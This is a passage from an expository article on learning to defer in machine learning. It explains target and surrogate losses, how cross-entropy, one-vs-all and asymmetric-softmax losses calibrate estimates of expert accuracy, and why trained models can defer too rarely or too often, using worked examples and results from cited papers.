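# Surrogate losses in learning to defer, and why trained models can defer too rarely

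## Deciding between a model and an expert, and what counts as deferring too rarely

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns both how to label inputs and which inputs to hand to an expert instead. The expert is usually a person, such as a radiologist or a content moderator, but it can also be a large, expensive model used alongside a small one for difficult inputs. David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the setting in its present form in a 2018 paper. Older research on classifiers that can decline to answer, which C. K. Chow began in 1957, does not consider how well anyone else would do on the declined cases.

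*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang et al., 2023) illustrates the setting with a chest X-ray that may or may not show pneumonia. The classifier takes the image and predicts one of K labels, here two. The deferral rule, which many papers call the rejector, takes the same image and decides whether to use the classifier's answer or have a radiologist read the scan instead. The radiologist may know things the image does not show, such as the patient's history, but may also be wrong. In the example, the true label comes from a consensus of three or more radiologists, while the expert is a single reader who had no part in that consensus. Training therefore needs both the true label and the expert's own answer for each image, which makes the data expensive to collect. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier handles, and the deferral rate is one minus coverage.

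### The target loss and the best rule

The target loss is the quantity by which the designers judge the whole system. Write h(x) for the classifier's label on input x, y for the true label and m for the expert's answer, and let r(x) = 1 mean that the system defers. Then

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=0\} + (\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}+c)\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=1\}\,\big]$$

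where $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over cases. On kept inputs the system pays for the classifier's errors. On deferred inputs it pays for the expert's errors plus a fixed price of asking, c, in units of one error: c = 0.3 means that a consultation costs as much as three tenths of a mistake. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set up the loss in this way with the price as an option, and much later work leaves it at zero. A hospital short of radiologists might instead cap the deferral rate.

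The best decision follows from comparing two numbers at each input. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the probability that y is the true label given x, and a(x) the probability that the expert is right at x. If the system keeps the input, it can do no better than name the most probable label, with expected loss $1-\max_y \eta_y(x)$. If it defers, the expected loss is $1-a(x)+c$. So it should defer when

$$a(x) \;\ge\; \max_y \eta_y(x) + c.$$

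Mozannar and Sontag prove the case where consulting the expert is free (c = 0). Liu, Cao and colleagues state in *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) that when there is a fee c, the expert's accuracy must exceed the classifier's by at least c. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) applies the same logic to several experts with different fees. It adds each expert's fee to that expert's expected error, and the best choice is the one with the lowest total.

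This rule assumes an ideal classifier. Nobody working from the image alone can beat the most probable label on average, so if the expert saw only the image, an ideal classifier would gain nothing by deferring, even with no penalty for doing so. Mozannar and Sontag make a similar point about their X-ray experiments. In practice, deferring helps either because the expert knows something that is missing from the input or because the actual classifier falls short of the ideal, and the second reason probably applies to most trained systems. For a fixed classifier, the rule should therefore use the probability that the classifier is correct at x in place of $\max_y \eta_y(x)$. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state this version in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* and credit it to Chow. Under it, the system defers when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's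 by c or more.

### Why training uses a substitute loss

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. This doesn't work with the target loss, which counts errors. A tiny change in a weight nearly always leaves every decision unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and where a decision does flip, the loss jumps and the gradient is undefined. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) gives this lack of continuity and differentiability as the reason direct minimisation is intractable for most classes of model.

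Better search algorithms do not solve the general case either. Mozannar and colleagues studied two-label problems in which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule are known to exist that together make no errors. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a linear pair with an error rate even slightly below one half, the rate of a coin toss, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Exact solvers do work on moderately sized linear problems.

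Training usually minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the target loss. In the common design, the model produces K class scores and a defer score, written ⊥, and the system defers when ⊥ is the highest of the K + 1 scores. Two surrogates of this kind, a cross-entropy loss and a one-vs-all loss, recur throughout the literature.

The main argument for using a surrogate loss is a proof that it is consistent, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions, with unlimited data, yields the optimal decisions. Formally, if the expected surrogate loss of a sequence of models approaches its lowest possible value, the expected target loss of their decisions does too. Losses without this guarantee can lead to suboptimal decisions even with unlimited data. But consistency guarantees optimal decisions only in this idealised limit.

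With finite training data, two consistent methods can differ widely in accuracy. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag trained on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who knew five classes perfectly and guessed on the others. Their cross-entropy surrogate reached 70.12% system accuracy. Another consistent method, which fits one model to the labels and another to the expert's reliability and then compares their confidence, reached 62.33%. When Mozannar and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with the same kind of expert and a simple three-layer network, the gap widened to 78.5% against 62.1%. But on CIFAR-10H, where the expert answers come from people, the two-model method was slightly ahead, at 96.8% against 96.0%.

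The consistency guarantee applies only when training searches over all possible functions. As Mozannar and colleagues stress, it no longer holds when the search is restricted to, for example, linear models. (A separate property, realizable consistency, covers limited model classes that contain a zero-error system.) Consistency also describes only what happens at the surrogate's minimum. Gradient descent usually stops short of that minimum, so the shape of the surrogate along the way affects how the trained system behaves. With several experts, according to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), the cross-entropy surrogate rescales the local geometry of training by the number of experts who are right on an example, so some examples influence training more than others for reasons unrelated to the best decision.

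Any of these gaps can make a system defer too rarely or too often. When data is limited or training stops early, for example, the direction of the error depends on the loss, the model and the expert.

### A hundred cases

In this invented example, 60 of 100 cases are easy and 40 are hard. The classifier is right on 95% of the easy cases and the expert on 90%. On the hard cases, the classifier is right 60% of the time and the expert 85%. The input shows whether a case is easy or hard, but nothing else about who will get it right.

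| What the system does | Coverage | Right answers | Loss per case, c = 0 | Loss per case, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers the 40 hard cases | 60% | 91 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Never defers | 100% | 81 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always defers | 0% | 88 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Defers 40 of the easy cases | 60% | 79 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

When deferring carries no penalty, the best system defers the hard cases and gets 91 right, ten more than if it never deferred. The expert has a 25-point advantage on the hard cases, so the two policies tie when the penalty c is 0.25. Above that, for example at c = 0.3, never deferring is optimal.

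Never deferring (100% coverage) is therefore a bad mistake in one column and the right answer in the other. Whether a low deferral rate is too low depends on the target loss. A system under-defers when it keeps inputs that it should hand over to minimise that loss, and over-defers when it hands over inputs that it should keep. The system in the last row of the table does both. It defers exactly as often as the best system but does worse than one that never defers, because it sends the expert the wrong 40 cases. So we can't reliably tell from the deferral rate alone whether a system under-defers or over-defers, even when we know the optimal rate.

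Under-deferral also varies in degree. At c = 0, a system that defers only 20 of the hard cases gets 86 right, which loses five correct answers but is not a breakdown. The extreme is never-defer collapse, in which the trained rule keeps practically every input although deferring some would lower the target loss. The second row shows a collapse at c = 0 but not at c = 0.3.

In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag trained a system on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who were perfect on some classes, and it learned never to defer. They used an older surrogate, a mixture-of-experts loss adapted from the 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel. They also proved that this loss is not consistent, so the result alone does not count against the consistent surrogates. In the 2023 comparison, with an expert perfect on five of the ten classes, the same loss scored 55.0%, the lowest of seven methods. The set-up implies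 that the expert's own accuracy was also 55%, since the expert was always right on half the images and right one time in ten on the rest. The match suggests, but does not prove, that the system was deferring on nearly every image. If so, the same loss failed in opposite directions in two studies of similar tasks, and differences in network and training were enough to reverse the failure.

Classifier underfitting is a separate fault, in which the classifier fits even its training data worse than it would after ordinary training. *Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert* showed in 2022 that existing losses can encourage underfitting when the penalty for deferring is high, and Liu and colleagues found it in 2026 with several experts and no penalty. The surrogates were consistent in both cases. Suppose that in the invented example such training cuts the classifier's accuracy to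 85% on the easy cases and 50% on the hard ones, with c = 0. The expert is now better on both groups. A system that still keeps the 60 easy cases, and so defers the 40% that was ideal for the original classifier, gets 85 right, while deferring every case would get 88. Of the six answers lost against the original 91, three are lost because the classifier is worse, and no deferral rule can recover them. The other three are lost because the system defers too little for the classifier it now has.

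However, a classifier's low accuracy across all inputs is not always harmful. A classifier that is right on 95% of the easy cases and only 30% of the hard ones can still be part of a system that is 91% accurate if the hard cases go to the expert. Joint training can produce this specialisation by design, but it becomes dangerous when the deferral rule fails to send the hard cases to the expert.

### Testing for under-deferral

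Because these two faults mix, the fair test of a deferral rule holds the classifier fixed. It compares the system's target loss on data not used in training with that of the best deferral rule available for the same classifier. The system defers too rarely if the better rule lowers the target loss by deferring on inputs that the system keeps. Comparing the classifier with one trained in the ordinary way then shows whether it underfits.

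The best deferral rule for a fixed classifier has to be estimated. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies small models that defer to larger ones, describes a direct way to do this. For each case in a validation set, record +1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the classifier is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Then fit a model that predicts this number for new inputs without consulting the expert. Deferring when the prediction is at least c approximates the optimal rule. A simpler check is to shift the threshold at which the defer score beats the class scores, as Mozannar and colleagues do to plot accuracy against coverage. This can show whether a system defers too little or too much overall, but it cannot fix a bad ordering of the cases.

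The benchmark must not use hindsight. If the classifier and expert in the original example made mistakes independently, at least one would be right on about 97 of the 100 cases, but no rule based on the input could choose the right one every time. Even the optimal system would therefore appear to fail against a benchmark of 97. The test also needs the expert's answers on cases the system does not defer, and ordinary use never supplies those answers.

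Published results often leave out figures that the test requires. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays with readings by up to ten radiologists, pooled into a single expert. The model alone was right 92.0% of the time and the pooled radiologists 91.9%. A standard system with a fixed classifier and a trained deferral rule was also right 92.0% of the time, so deferral did not improve accuracy. Sun and colleagues suspect overfitting on a modest dataset. But with two options this close in accuracy, a system would score about 92% whether it never deferred, always deferred or deferred at random, and Sun and colleagues report no deferral rate for the standard system. The 38.2% rate they do report is for a variant that could also send cases to radiologists with the model's guidance, and which reached 97.5% accuracy. To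 tell whether the standard system deferred too rarely or too often, one would need to know how many readings it deferred and, among those it kept, how often the radiologists would have been right where the model was wrong.

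## What the cross-entropy and one-vs-all losses teach a model

Mozannar and Sontag built the first consistent surrogate for learning to defer with more than two labels by treating deferral as one more class. The softmax function turns the K class scores and the defer score into positive numbers that sum to one. The number for label k is $p_k$, and the number for deferral, called the defer probability, is $p_\perp$. Training assumes no penalty for asking the expert (c = 0).

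### Deferral as class K + 1

The loss starts from what the target loss charges for each possible action on a training example. Mozannar and Sontag weight the logarithm of each output by how much cheaper that action is than the dearest one. Wrong labels then have weight zero, the true label always has weight one, and deferral has weight one only when the expert was right:

$$\ell_{CE} = -\log p_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_\perp$$

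If the expert was wrong, the cross-entropy surrogate is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with deferral as one more wrong answer. If the expert was right, the true label and deferral are both right answers. The outputs must sum to one, so raising the probability of one right answer leaves less for the other.

Suppose an input has three possible labels with probabilities η = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the expert is right 70% of the time. If the training set has 100 copies of this input, they add 60, 30 and 10 terms to the loss for the three labels and 70 for deferral, or 170 in total. Cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs match the proportions of the terms, so the best outputs are 60/170, 30/170, 10/170 and 70/170, or 0.353, 0.176, 0.059 and 0.412. Deferral has the highest output, so the system defers. This is the right decision, because the expert is right 70% of the time and the most likely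 label is right only 60% of the time.

The general derivation has the same shape. Averaged over labels and expert answers, the loss at input x is

$$-\sum_{y} \eta_y(x)\log p_y \;-\; a(x)\log p_\perp .$$

The weights sum to 1 + a(x). Minimising under the condition that the outputs sum to one makes each output proportional to its weight:

$$p_y^* = \frac{\eta_y(x)}{1+a(x)}, \qquad p_\perp^* = \frac{a(x)}{1+a(x)} .$$

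Every output has the same denominator, so the outputs have the same order as the η's and a(x). The most probable label therefore still scores highest among the labels, and the model defers exactly when a(x) is at least as large as the highest η, which is the optimal rule when deferring carries no extra penalty. This is essentially Mozannar and Sontag's consistency proof. The proof sets the scores at each input separately, so it assumes the model can represent any function. Mozannar and Sontag also offer a variant that reweights the examples the expert got right, but it is not consistent.

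### Reading the expert's accuracy back

The minimiser holds more information than the decision. A hospital may want to know how reliable the radiologist is on a given scan, either to show the estimate to staff or to weigh it against a fee. Solving $p_\perp = a/(1+a)$ for a gives

$$\hat a(x) = \frac{p_\perp(x)}{1-p_\perp(x)} ,$$

and dividing each class output by the same $1-p_\perp$ gives back the class probabilities. In the example, 0.412/0.588 is 0.7 and 0.353/0.588 is 0.6, as they should be.

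The exact minimiser never gives deferral a probability above one half, because no expert is right more than 100% of the time. A trained network's softmax output can exceed one half, and the formula then gives an impossible expert accuracy, such as 1.5 for a defer probability of 0.6. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) pointed this out, using an extreme case in which the expert is always right and the input leaves two labels equally likely. The exact minimiser is then (¼, ¼, ½), which puts only half the probability on deferral even though the expert is perfect and the classifier can only guess. A network that put 0.9 on deferral would make the same correct decision, but its implied expert accuracy would be 9. Verma and Nalisnick suspect that training often finds solutions like this, which perform well without minimising the loss.

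Even below one half the conversion magnifies mistakes. With a true accuracy of 0.7, a defer probability that is 0.05 too high gives an estimate of 0.86, and one that is 0.05 too low gives 0.57. The upward error is the larger one, so pure noise in the defer probability inflates the estimated accuracy on average. (These are worked examples, not results from either paper.)

Verma and Nalisnick then tested whether trained networks estimate the expert's accuracy to be above 1. They trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The network's estimate was above 1 on 3,940 of the 10,000 test images.

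Capping the estimate at 1 makes it a valid probability but doesn't make it accurate. The usual measure of accuracy here is expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups the test inputs by the expert's estimated accuracy, finds the gap between each group's average estimate and the share of cases the expert got right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The capped estimates had a calibration error of 7.58%. The cap also produced a large cluster of images on which the expert's estimated risk of error was zero, though this expert was wrong at least a quarter of the time on every class.

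Verma and Nalisnick also tried skipping the conversion and using the defer probability itself as the estimate of the expert's chance of being correct. With an expert who was perfect on seven classes and guessed on three, the calibration error was 37.15%. Even an ideally trained model would have most of this error. The correct defer probability for a perfect expert is 0.5, so the estimate would be 50 points off on 70% of the images, or about 35 points overall.

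### One yes-or-no question per output

The one-vs-all loss, which Verma and Nalisnick proposed as the remedy, keeps the same K + 1 scores and drops the requirement that anything sum to one. Write $g_k$ for the score of label k, $g_\perp$ for the defer score, and φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) for the logistic loss, which is small when z is large and positive. Then

$$\ell_{OvA} = \phi(g_y) + \sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-g_k) + \mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\phi(g_\perp) + \mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\phi(-g_\perp).$$

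The one-vs-all loss trains the score for each class k to predict whether the label is k, and the defer score to predict whether the expert is right. The average loss splits into K + 1 separate binary problems. With the logistic loss, the best score g in each problem is the one whose sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), equals the probability of a yes. The sigmoids of the ideal class scores therefore equal η, and the sigmoid of the ideal defer score equals a. These probabilities need no further conversion and cannot exceed 1. In the running example, the ideal scores are 0.41, −0.85 and −2.20 for the labels and 0.85 for deferral. Because the sigmoid rises with the score, taking the highest score again gives the optimal rule.

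A drawback of this separation is that the class estimates need not sum to one, so Verma and Nalisnick rely only on the estimate for the top label. They also warn that one-vs-all training may work poorly when data is scarce or some classes are very rare.

The one-vs-all loss clearly improved calibration in most tests. Calibration error fell from 7.58% with cross-entropy to 3.01% with one-vs-all for the 75%/20% expert, from 3.32% to 1.68% for the expert who was perfect on seven classes, and from 3.72% to 0.68% for one who guessed on every image. With the good expert but random training labels, the two losses had nearly equal errors, 2.07% and 2.05%.

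Verma and Nalisnick also tried HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven categories. The expert was a second neural network, 74% accurate, which also received details such as the patient's age and sex, to imitate a doctor who knows more than the image shows. They compared the distribution of the expert's estimated error with that of its true error, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions are identical. The distance was 26.72 for cross-entropy, again with the cap, and 8.02 for one-vs-all. One-vs-all also matched or beat the alternatives in accuracy on skin lesions, galaxy images and hate speech, though the experts in all of these experiments were simulated.

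### Why the fault lies in the symmetry

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, argue that unbounded estimates of expert accuracy come from the symmetry of the loss, not from softmax. The cross-entropy surrogate follows a general recipe that takes any consistent loss for K + 1 classes, applies it to the true label, and applies it again to the extra class whenever the expert is right. A loss is symmetric if shuffling the outputs shuffles the losses in the same way, so that no output gets special treatment. Cao and colleagues prove that whenever the recipe starts from a symmetric loss and the resulting surrogate allows probability estimates, there is an estimator of expert accuracy with no upper limit. Any bounded estimator for the same surrogate is a modified version of that one, such as one with its values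 capped.

The defer probability should not exceed one half, but a symmetric loss treats deferral like any other class, whose probability can be anything up to 1. One-vs-all has the same fault if one applies the recipe to it unchanged. Each correct expert answer then also counts as a "no" for every label, and the minimiser is again η/(1 + a) and a/(1 + a). Verma and Nalisnick's version leaves out those extra "no" answers, and this asymmetry keeps its estimates within bounds.

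So Cao and colleagues built an asymmetric softmax. The class probabilities are an ordinary softmax over the K class scores alone, with the defer score left out:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{g_j}}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{e^{g_\perp}}{e^{g_\perp} + R},$$

where R is the sum of $e^{g_j}$ over all the labels except the top one. The odd-looking R is there for a reason. The top label's probability is $e^{g}/(e^{g}+R)$ with its own score in place of g, and the estimate for the expert is the same function of the defer score. Whichever of the two scores is higher therefore has the higher probability, and both stay below 1. In the running example, exponentiated class scores of 6, 3 and 1 give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. R is then 4, and an exponentiated defer score of 9.33 gives 9.33/13.33, or 0.7.

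The loss adds a cross-entropy term for the label to a two-way term for the expert:

$$\ell_{A} = -\log q_y - \mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\log q_\perp - \mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\log(1-q_\perp).$$

Its minimiser is $q_k = \eta_k$ and $q_\perp = a$, so it is consistent. Cao and colleagues also prove that if the average surrogate loss is within δ of its minimum, the error rates of the whole system and of the classifier alone are each within √(2δ) of their best possible values. The bound on the classifier's own error matters because the optimal rule doesn't constrain the classifier's predictions on inputs that go to the expert.

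Their experiments compared the losses on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and on four other tasks. The experts were simulated for CIFAR-100, while the other tasks used expert answers derived from real data. The table gives selected results, averaged over five runs. Each cell lists the system's error, its coverage and the calibration error of the expert-accuracy estimate, all in per cent. Expert-accuracy estimates above 1 are capped.

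| Task and expert | Cross-entropy | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, expert 94% right on 60 classes | 18.7 / 40.3 / 11.1 | 19.6 / 70.4 / 7.3 | 19.3 / 84.7 / 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, expert 75% right on 60 classes | 24.1 / 60.3 / 18.7 | 22.8 / 79.8 / 6.1 | 22.5 / 92.6 / 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10H | 3.8 / 41.3 / 6.6 | 4.0 / 92.8 / 1.0 | 3.7 / 94.2 / 0.9 |
| Hate speech | 8.7 / 70.2 / 4.0 | 9.6 / 77.2 / 1.7 | 8.1 / 82.0 / 1.5 |
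| ImageNet-16H, noisier images | 15.1 / 26.4 / 22.9 | 14.2 / 21.6 / 11.6 | 12.6 / 39.5 / 8.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 10.3 / 15.5 / 6.7 | 10.1 / 19.5 / 4.0 | 10.1 / 14.2 / 3.9 |

The two asymmetric losses give better calibration than cross-entropy in every row, which confirms Verma and Nalisnick's result from the year before and extends it to real rather than simulated experts.

The evidence that symmetry is the cause is more mixed. Cao and colleagues also trained the symmetric one-vs-all loss, which has the same fault according to their theorem. After capping, its calibration error was almost the same as the asymmetric version's on hate speech (1.8% against 1.7%), on the noisier ImageNet-16H images (11.7% against 11.6%) and with the 94% expert on 60 classes (7.7% against 7.3%). It was clearly higher on chest X-rays (6.7% against 4.0%) and CIFAR-10H (2.5% against 1.0%). Symmetry explains how an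 estimate can exceed 1, but it seems a poor predictor of how inaccurate a given trained network's estimates will be.

### When a wrong estimate changes a decision

If the system takes the highest of its K + 1 scores, the faulty conversion does no harm. It divides the defer probability and every class output by the same number, $1-p_\perp$, so their order stays the same. An estimate above 1 arises only when the defer probability is over one half. No label can then match it, so the system defers whether or not the estimate is capped. In the running example, the top label has probability 0.6, so the system defers for any estimate of the expert's accuracy from 0.6 upwards.

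A wrong estimate of the expert's accuracy does matter under the highest-score rule if the estimate and the true accuracy fall on opposite sides of the top label's score. If that score is between 55% and 65%, the system will wrongly defer to an expert who is right 55% of the time but is estimated at 65%, and will wrongly fail to defer to one who is right 65% of the time but is estimated at 55%. This may be why the system's accuracy rose slightly when Verma and Nalisnick rescaled the defer score of a trained one-vs-all model to calibrate it further, without rescaling the class scores to match.

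Overconfidence about the expert that would not affect the decision under the highest-score rule can affect it if we add a penalty for consultation after training. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 of an error. In the running example, the expert's advantage over the top label is only 0.1, so the system should not defer. But suppose the network assigns 0.52 to deferral instead of 0.412, while keeping the labels in their correct proportions. The estimated expert accuracy is then 1.08 and the estimated advantage is 0.48, so the system defers. Capping the estimated accuracy at 1 reduces the advantage to 0.4, which still exceeds the penalty.

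Estimates that are too high, including every estimate above 1, push the system towards deferring too often. Estimates that are too low can make it defer too rarely. With a deferral penalty of 0.05, the system should defer, but if the defer probability came out at 0.39, the estimated advantage would be only 0.04 and the system would keep the input.

Thresholds on the raw cross-entropy outputs can also defer the wrong inputs when the deferral budget is limited, even if training is perfect. The inputs to defer are those on which a(x) exceeds the top η by the most, and the raw outputs do not preserve that ranking. To simulate a hospital with limited radiologist time, Mozannar and Sontag ranked chest X-rays by how far the defer output exceeded the highest class output, and deferred from the top of the list until they reached the coverage they wanted. Verma and Nalisnick handled deferral budgets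 in much the same way.

Suppose the expert is right 100% of the time on one scan and the classifier 75%, while on a second scan the expert is right 75% of the time and the classifier 52%. The expert's advantage is 25 points on the first and 23 on the second, so if the radiologist can read only one, it should be the first. But the gap between the softmax outputs is 0.125 on the first and 0.131 on the second, and the gap between the scores before softmax is also larger on the second. Ranking scans by either gap therefore sends the wrong ones to the radiologist, though it doesn't change how many are sent. Converting the softmax outputs back to η and a before subtracting avoids this mistake, provided the estimates are good. With one-vs-all, the sigmoids need no conversion.

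### Which way trained systems err

In the published experiments, models trained with cross-entropy seem more often to defer too much than too little. Under the highest-score rule, the system defers all 3,940 CIFAR-10 images with estimates above 1 to an expert who is right at most 75% of the time, which should result in at least 985 errors. An ordinarily trained 28-layer network in Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 experiments was 90.47% accurate, which is about 950 errors on the entire test set. A system with that classifier would have done better never to defer. These figures come from two different papers, though, and the jointly trained classifier may have been weaker than the ordinary one. If so, the system was right to defer some of those images.

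Cao and colleagues interpret the low coverage of the cross-entropy loss in their results as a sign that it defers more than necessary. The results with the 75% expert fit that interpretation, because cross-entropy both defers more and makes more errors there. The evidence is weaker with the 94% expert on 60 classes. Cross-entropy kept 40% of the images and asymmetric softmax kept 85%, but their errors were 18.7% and 19.3%, a difference well within the noise. If consultations carry no penalty, neither system over-defers relative to the other. These figures imply that a penalty of about 0.014 errors per consultation would be enough to make asymmetric softmax the better system.

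The newer loss may also have been deferring too rarely at 85% coverage. In 2020, with the same kind of expert, Mozannar and Sontag's cross-entropy system reached a lower error, 14.9%, at 66% coverage. The two studies are not directly comparable, however, because Mozannar and Sontag enlarged their training data with cropped and flipped images.

Cao and colleagues also report errors under a cap on deferrals, but these figures are hard to accept as a measure of how well the classifier does on inputs it takes back from the expert. On the chest X-rays, a task with two labels, cross-entropy has a 77.5% error when it may defer only 10% of the images, far worse than random guessing. To meet that cap, the classifier has to take back 74.5% of the images, so the published error is about what one would get by marking every image it takes back as wrong. If the scoring worked that way, the capped errors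 mostly repeat the coverage figures and are little evidence of the classifier's accuracy.

The chest X-rays are also an exception to the pattern in coverage. The model trained with asymmetric softmax kept 14.2% of them and the one trained with cross-entropy kept 15.5%, with errors of 10.1% and 10.3%, although the asymmetric softmax model estimated the expert's accuracy much better.

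## Why a model that memorises its training data stops deferring

The ideal outputs for cross-entropy and one-vs-all come from averaging over many copies of the same input, but a real training set rarely has copies. Each photograph or X-ray appears once, with one true label and one answer from the expert, and a large enough network can fit each example separately. It then learns that the expert was right about a particular image rather than that the expert is right about 70% of similar images, which removes most of the reason to defer.

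### The best outputs for a single example

Under the cross-entropy surrogate with no penalty for deferring, the loss on an example the expert got wrong is $-\log p_y$, which is lowest when the true label has all the probability. If the expert was right, the loss is $-\log p_y - \log p_\perp$. The two terms have equal weight, so this loss is lowest when the true label and deferral each have probability one half. On a memorised example, deferral therefore has either no probability or the same probability as the true label.

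Adding a penalty c for deferral breaks the tie in favour of the true label. If c = 0.1 and the expert was right, the penalty is 0 for the true label, 0.1 for deferral and 1 for a wrong label. Mozannar and Sontag weight each action by the largest penalty minus its own, which gives weights of 1, 0.9 and 0. The best outputs are then 1/1.9 = 0.526 for the true label and 0.9/1.9 = 0.474 for deferral. If the expert was wrong, deferral has the largest penalty, so its weight is zero, and the wrong labels get a small weight, an effect known as label smoothing. For any positive c, the true label's best output is strictly higher than deferral's on every memorised example.

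The one-vs-all loss behaves much the same way. It has K + 1 separate yes-or-no problems, each with a definite answer on a single example. The ideal sigmoid is 1 for the true label and 0 for the other labels. For deferral, it is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. When the expert is right, the true label and deferral therefore tie at 1. If the designers penalise consultation by subtracting c = 0.1 from the deferral sigmoid, deferral scores 0.9 and the model predicts the label instead.

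Mozannar and Sontag's rule defers when the deferral score ties with the highest class score, so a network that hit its cross-entropy targets exactly would defer every training example on which the expert was right. Trained networks only come close to those targets, and the small remaining errors determine whether they defer. Memorisation therefore makes the decisions on these examples arbitrary when consulting the expert is free, and makes the model keep all of them when it is not.

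Near-ties of this kind may be one reason deferral rates are hard to control. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared image classifiers trained under ten settings of the deferral costs, and slight changes in those costs led to major differences in the deferral rate. If the label and deferral nearly tie on much of the data, a small change in their relative weight will change many decisions at once. But methods in the same comparison that only threshold the classifier's uncertainty also jumped to total deferral after small changes, so near-ties in a surrogate loss can't be the whole explanation.

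### The target loss gives no reason to defer either

The target loss has the same problem as the surrogates when measured on memorised data. A classifier that labels every training example correctly leaves no errors for the expert to fix. Keeping an example adds nothing to the loss, while deferring it adds c, plus 1 if the expert was wrong. Never deferring therefore gives the lowest possible training loss. It is the only optimum if c is positive, but if c = 0, systems that defer only where the expert was right achieve the same loss.

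Suppose the 100 cases in the invented example, 60 easy and 40 hard, were the training set, and the classifier had memorised them and got them all right. Deferring the 40 hard cases to an expert who is right on 85% of them would add six errors. On 100 new cases, where the classifier is right on only 60% of the hard ones, the same policy would remove ten errors. Someone who compared the example's four policies by their target loss on the training set would choose never to defer, even without using a surrogate.

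*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* describes an ideal rule that, when deferral is heavily penalised, uses the true labels to defer only where the small model is wrong and the large one is right. On data the small model has memorised, it makes no errors, so even this rule would never defer. The lack of deferral is therefore partly due to judging deferral on memorised data, and a better surrogate trained on the same data would not fully fix it.

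### From training examples to new inputs

What the system does with an input outside the training set depends on how the network interpolates between memorised examples, and two simple assumptions about this lead to different answers. Take the earlier input, with label probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expert is right 70% of the time, whatever the label, so the system should defer. Suppose this input is new and the memorised examples around it have labels and expert answers in these proportions.

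If the network averages its neighbours' cross-entropy *probabilities*, deferral gets 0.7 × ½ = 0.35 and the top label gets 0.6 × (0.7 × ½ + 0.3 × 1) = 0.39. The system therefore keeps the input, even though the expert is more likely to be right. In general, if η is the top label's probability, the system defers only when the expert's accuracy reaches 2η/(1 + η). That threshold is 75% here, where 60% should be enough, and about 95% when the top label is right 90% of the time. The system defers too rarely, but it doesn't stop deferring altogether.

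Suppose instead that the network averages its neighbours' *scores*, and that on each memorised example every right answer has a score of 6 and everything else has 0. The average scores are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6 for the labels and 4.2 for deferral, so the system correctly defers. The defer probability is about 0.60, even though no single neighbour's is above 0.5, because most neighbours have a high defer score, while their differing labels lower the average score of each label.

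The one-vs-all loss gives the right decision under both assumptions, since averaging its zeros and ones simply gives back η and a. (All of these calculations are illustrations, not published results, and real networks need not follow either pattern.)

In 2022, Verma and Nalisnick found defer probabilities above one half. Averaging the probabilities of memorised examples cannot produce such values, because no memorised example has a defer probability that high. Averaging their scores can, but so can a network that has not memorised its data. Verma and Nalisnick's network may not have done so, because they stopped training once the validation loss had gone 20 epochs (passes through the training data) without improving.

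Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10 are a more direct test. They trained for 200 epochs, until the network fitted the training set perfectly. The expert was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. Despite having memorised the training data, the cross-entropy system still deferred often on test images. It classified 25.7% of them itself when trained on 1,000 images, 46.5% with 10,000, 50% with 20,000 and 71.35% with the full 50,000. Mozannar and Sontag interpreted this increase as healthy adaptation, because the classifier's accuracy on the images it didn't defer also rose, from 62.84% to 95.42%.

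Coverage also suggests over-deferral with little data and some under-deferral with plenty. Half the test images belong to classes on which the expert is never wrong, so a system that keeps 71.35% of the images must be keeping at least 21% of the test set that the expert would have got right. A system that defers 74.3% must be sending the expert at least 24% of the test set on which the expert can only guess. These minimums are calculated with hindsight, and some of the decisions behind them were reasonable because the deferral rule is given the image but not its class. Mozannar and Sontag report coverage for test images, not training images, so the prediction about memorised examples remains untested.

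### A collapse that develops during training

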